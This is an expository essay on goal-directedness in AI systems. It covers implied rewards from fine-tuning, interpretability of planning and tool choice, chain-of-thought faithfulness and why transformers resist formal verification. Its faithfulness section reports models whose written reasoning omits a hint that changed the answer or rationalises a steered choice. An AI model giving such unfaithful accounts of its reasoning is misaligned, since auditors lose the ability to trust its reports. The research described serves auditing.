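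Their argument about the precision of goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may be after this piece, any cheese, any food or anything yellow. Researchers can separate many of these goals by experiment, by offering yellow plastic for instance, just as they separated cheese from corners in the maze-solving network. A test can tell two goals apart if they lead to different choices in some situation, but some goals never do, and the list of possible goals is endless. A score is therefore always relative to a goal that somebody has specified. Two researchers who specify the same goal and follow the same procedure should still get the same result, so the score isn't subjective.

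They do have to agree on the procedure, however, because it can change which model scores higher. For example, the model that could build towers of 17 cm builds 16.5 cm, and a second model that could build 15.5 cm builds 15.3 cm. Measured against random choice, they score 0.75 and 0.6. Measured against building nothing, they score 0.97 and 0.99, so the second model now seems more goal-directed. Rajcic and Søgaard are right on this point, because the score depends on the comparison as well as the system.

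They also doubt that researchers can find goals inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two classification tasks, then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that networks don't contain goals, because different weights can produce the same policy, which makes it hard to identify the task from raw weights. Running each network on examples from both tasks would probably show which one it had learned.

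Their last major objection concerns agents that respond to one another. If a mouse moves away from the cheese while a rival watches, it may be bluffing or it may have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, an observer has to model what each mouse expects the other to do, and this quickly becomes too much to compute. That is a serious practical limit, but a quantity can be objective even when it is too hard to compute.

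Rajcic and Søgaard accept that these measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. They recommend simulations that show how agents behave over time and in context, without first assigning them goals. The models tested by Everitt and colleagues ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is the best evidence that the scores reflect something about the models. The models also ranked similarly in how often they measured a block and, except for the Gemini models, in how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. There would be little reason to expect this if the scores depended only on how the researchers set up each task. But all of these tests involved stacking blocks, and Everitt and colleagues say it would take hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains to establish that the measure can predict how a model will behave.

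## How far does the description carry over to language models?

The language models that stacked blocks and crossed grids produced only text, which other software turned into moves. We can describe such a model's policy at two levels.

At the lower level, each action is a token, which is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) treats writing as a Markov decision process. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition is deterministic because it only adds that token to the text. The process has no built-in reward, so developers have to construct one from data, such as people's judgements of finished answers.

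At the higher level, an action is a whole message or a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that makes other software do something, such as send an email. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give its probability as the product of its tokens' probabilities:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Here x is the text the model receives, called the prompt, and y₁ to yₘ are the tokens of its answer.

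A language model's most probable tool call may not start with its most probable token. Suppose a model can call send_email, send_message or delete_file. Its first token is "send" with a probability of 60% and "delete" with a probability of 40%. After "send", the two possible endings are equally likely, so each sending call has a probability of 30%. The most probable call is delete_file, at 40%, but a program that picks the most probable token at every step starts with "send" and never calls delete_file.

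Many different texts can also amount to the same action. A model can word a refusal in thousands of ways, and its probability of refusing is the sum of the probabilities of all those wordings. Nobody can list them all, so researchers estimate the total by sampling answers.

### Changing the policy without changing the weights

Lowering the temperature to 0.5 in this example raises the probability of "send" to 69% and lowers the probability of deleting a file to 31%. If the software applied the same temperature to whole calls instead of tokens, the probability of deleting a file would rise to 47%, even though the weights are the same.

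Instructions also change the policy, by fixing part of the network's input. A developer usually puts text such as "you are a customer service assistant" in front of every conversation. The network still computes the same function from text to next token, but two companies that give one model different instructions deploy different policies.

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation exceeds the limit, software has to drop or summarise the earlier parts, and any two histories that are reduced to the same text lead to the same action probabilities. If the dropped part included "don't delete anything", the policy no longer depends on that instruction.

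Tools add new actions and new observations. While the model is writing, its own output determines the next state, but after a tool call the next text comes from outside the model, such as a web page or an error message. The software can also block a call, as a shield can block a car's action, or ask a person to approve it. A claim about what "the model" does is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the instructions, sampling settings, memory and tools.

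### The reward implied by fine-tuning

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then fine-tune it. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns a reward that predicts their choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model to maximise

expected reward − β · KL(π, π_ref)

The second term is a penalty for leaving a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it was before this stage. KL is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the new model's own answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Zeng and colleagues show that the best policy is

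π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reward raises or lowers the probabilities that the reference model already gave. An answer to which the reference model gave a probability of zero stays at zero, however high its reward.

We can also run the formula backwards, from the two models to the reward. Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers:

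r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] − β log[π(y′ | x)/π_ref(y′ | x)]

Suppose β is 0.1, and fine-tuning raises one answer's probability from 1% to 10% but leaves another's unchanged. The first answer's implied reward is then higher than the second's by 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23. Under the usual model of human comparisons, people would prefer the first answer over the second about 56% of the time. Direct preference optimization uses this inversion to train a model on comparisons without a separate reward network.

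An implied reward exists for any two models that give every answer some probability. Suppose a developer fine-tuned the model only to imitate written examples, or added random noise to its weights. If the probability of one answer still rose from 1% to 10% while the other's did not change, the formula would again give 0.23. With β set to 1, it would give 2.3, and we cannot determine from the weights which β to use.

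The implied reward therefore describes how the policy changed. It isn't evidence that the model represents a goal or compares answers by their reward, just as an objective that fits a bottle cap's behaviour doesn't make the bottle cap an optimizer. It also differs from a goal-directedness score, which measures how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal researchers chose. Even when developers train on a reward, the implied reward may not match it, because training only approximates the best policy.

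### Arithmetic by many heuristics

Researchers have to look inside a model to find out how it arrives at an answer. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama3-8B and three other models complete sums such as "226 − 68 =". A model could have memorised the answers or learned a general method, like the column subtraction children learn.

The researchers copied activations from a run on a different sum, one component at a time, and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. This identified a few attention heads that bring the numbers and the operator together and a series of feed-forward layers that produce the answer. This circuit kept 96% of the model's performance when they replaced all other components with average values. In each of the 16 later layers, about 200 units (1.5% of the layer) were enough.

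Most of these units responded to simple patterns. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to properties such as the first number being even. Many small contributions add up to make 158 the highest-scoring answer, so no single unit has to identify it.

A program classified 91% of the important units as heuristics of this kind. When Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the units of one type, accuracy, which started at 95%, fell by an average of 29% on the sums that the heuristic covered and by less on other sums. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or pure memorisation.

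The researchers chose the types of heuristic by looking at the units, so another team might divide them differently. The models read a number such as 226 as one token, which makes a digit-by-digit method harder to learn. They also answered immediately, whereas many newer models can write out the steps first.

### Planning a word ahead

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have looked for planning in language models. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that the 14-billion-weight version of Qwen-3 got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, while versions with 1.7 billion weights or fewer always chose "a". Features that represent "accountant" were already active in the larger model before it wrote the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely. Multiplying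 them by five greatly improved the 4- and 8-billion-weight versions on cases they had got wrong.

The same models planned much less when they wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet. When the researchers altered the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases. The models had settled on a sound early, but the words they wrote before the rhyme didn't lead up to it any better than the original words did. In 2025, Lindsey and others had found more planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a feature for "rabbit" influenced both the last word of a line and the words leading up to it.

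*Where's the Plan?* found that only one of its models, Gemma-3-27B, used rhyme information stored at the line break. The model seems to move the information there partway through its layers. Replacing the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with another rhyme changed the rhyme in up to 63% of completions. The same replacement had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which kept relying on the last word of the first line. The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, with success rates from 40% to 90%. The paper also didn't test whether the words between the line break and the rhyme prepare for it, so its standard for planning is less demanding than the Qwen-3 study's.

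### Choosing a tool

A tool call is closer to an action in the ordinary sense. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's activations just before it began to write, over two or three requests for each tool. They subtracted one tool's average from another's to get a direction from the first tool to the second. When they added this direction during a new request, eight models switched to the intended tool in 56% to 78% of pairs. Without it, the models chose that tool at most 1% of the time.

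Most of these edits were to the last layer, where they could affect only the first token of the call. They couldn't turn get_weather into get_news, because both begin with "get". Switching between send_email and send_message also failed. On one set of real tools, the edited call usually named a tool from the right group, such as finance, but it was the right tool only about a third of the time.

In the middle layers of three models, the direction worked better than one designed only to raise the score of a tool's name, which is all an edit at the last layer might do. Part of the choice is therefore already present before the model starts scoring tokens. Reading the right tool from the activations is weaker evidence, because a separate program given only the request could identify the tool about as well.

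### Does written reasoning describe the procedure?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token of this text becomes part of the history that later tokens depend on, so the reasoning can help produce the answer. But the model can also answer directly from the prompt. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes, as a typical result of this shortcut, a misleading hint in the prompt that changes the answer while the reasoning stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint.

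*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires a faithful account to include steps that affect the answer and to omit no critical cause. Reasoning that leaves out a hint critical to the answer fails the second condition, even if every step in it is correct.

One way to test the first condition is to plant an error. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct chains of thought, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B:

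| Test | Model's normal accuracy | Runs that followed the error to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The model seems to depend more on its written steps when the task is hard for it. The type of planted error doesn't explain the difference. The errors were numerical in GSM8K and verbal in the other two tests, but the model followed 64.5% of the numerical errors that Jia and Mu planted in difficult arithmetic problems.

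A model that doesn't follow an error in its reasoning may have ignored the reasoning, or read it and corrected the error. Only the first would suggest that the reasoning doesn't affect the answer. Jia and Mu used another language model to distinguish the two, and the share it labelled as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89% depending on how they worded its instructions. The figures in the table don't have this problem, since two people who labelled a sample agreed in every case on whether the model had followed the error.

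In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) asked whether the decision exists before the reasoning starts. They trained probes on two reasoning models to predict whether the models would call a tool. Before the first word of reasoning, the probes scored over 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Steering the models along the corresponding direction reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test.

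The reasoning often changed to justify the new decision. In one example, a user asks the model to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. The model normally replies that it can't play music, but under steering it reasons that it should set the volume to 100.

This is good evidence that written reasoning can rationalise a choice that has another cause, but weaker evidence that models normally decide before they reason. The request alone can make it fairly obvious whether a tool is needed, so a probe might succeed by detecting the type of request rather than a decision. The researchers also kept steering the model while it wrote its reasoning, so the steering could have changed the choice by changing the reasoning.

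In some models, the decision seems to form during the reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that steering before the reasoning often changed the answers of ordinary chat models but had a negligible effect on GPT-OSS-20B, a model trained to reason. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies a model that decides whether to intervene. Probes could hardly predict its decision from its activations until near the end of its reasoning, when their score rose to 0.976. They scored 0.997 at the start when the model had to answer without reasoning.

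Reading the reasoning is not enough to tell these cases apart. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for internal concepts that a model used both in its reasoning and when it answered directly, and then removed them. The effect on the answer varied greatly between layers, and the amount of overlap did not reliably predict it. An auditor therefore needs a causal test on the specific model and type of task before treating written reasoning as the decision procedure.

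### Why developers test instead of proving

Nobody can currently prove much about what a large language model will do. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) reports that little work has been done on verifying transformers. Marzari and colleagues write that existing methods fit transformers badly because of the mathematics of attention and the varying length of the history.

Attention uses a softmax, which has no straight-line pieces for a verifier to check one by one. Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two tokens with values 0 and 1, and the second token's score is higher by s. The head's output is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which has no straight segment. Linear relaxation can still bound this curve with straight lines, but the gaps between the curve and its bounds can add up over many layers and tokens.

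The number of possible histories is also enormous. The compact proofs about finding the largest of four numbers covered about 17 million inputs. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, like Llama 3's, there are about 10⁵¹ texts of only ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model would, in the worst case, have to try every text. Proofs become practical only when the set of texts has a compact description the verifier can use, such as a simple grammar. Another approach is to train the model so that small input changes have only small effects, but the resulting guarantees are weak, and the training limits the sharp shifts of attention that transformers rely on.

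Even with faster verifiers, a proof would still need a formally stated property. The rule "never call delete_file" is easy to state, and ordinary software can enforce it by blocking the call. But there is no formal statement of "stay within the authorised task", because deleting the same file may be what one user asked for and a serious violation for another, depending on what each meant. A proof about a whole run would also need a model of everything the tools can reach, including websites and other people.

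Developers therefore run the model on many sampled tasks and have people or other models judge the results. As with test runs of a car, finding no failures only puts a probable upper bound on the failure rate under the conditions tested. For a language model, those conditions include the sampling settings.

For example, if a developer tests the model with three tools by always taking the most probable token, it will never delete a file. With the same weights and a temperature of 1, it will delete a file in 40% of runs.
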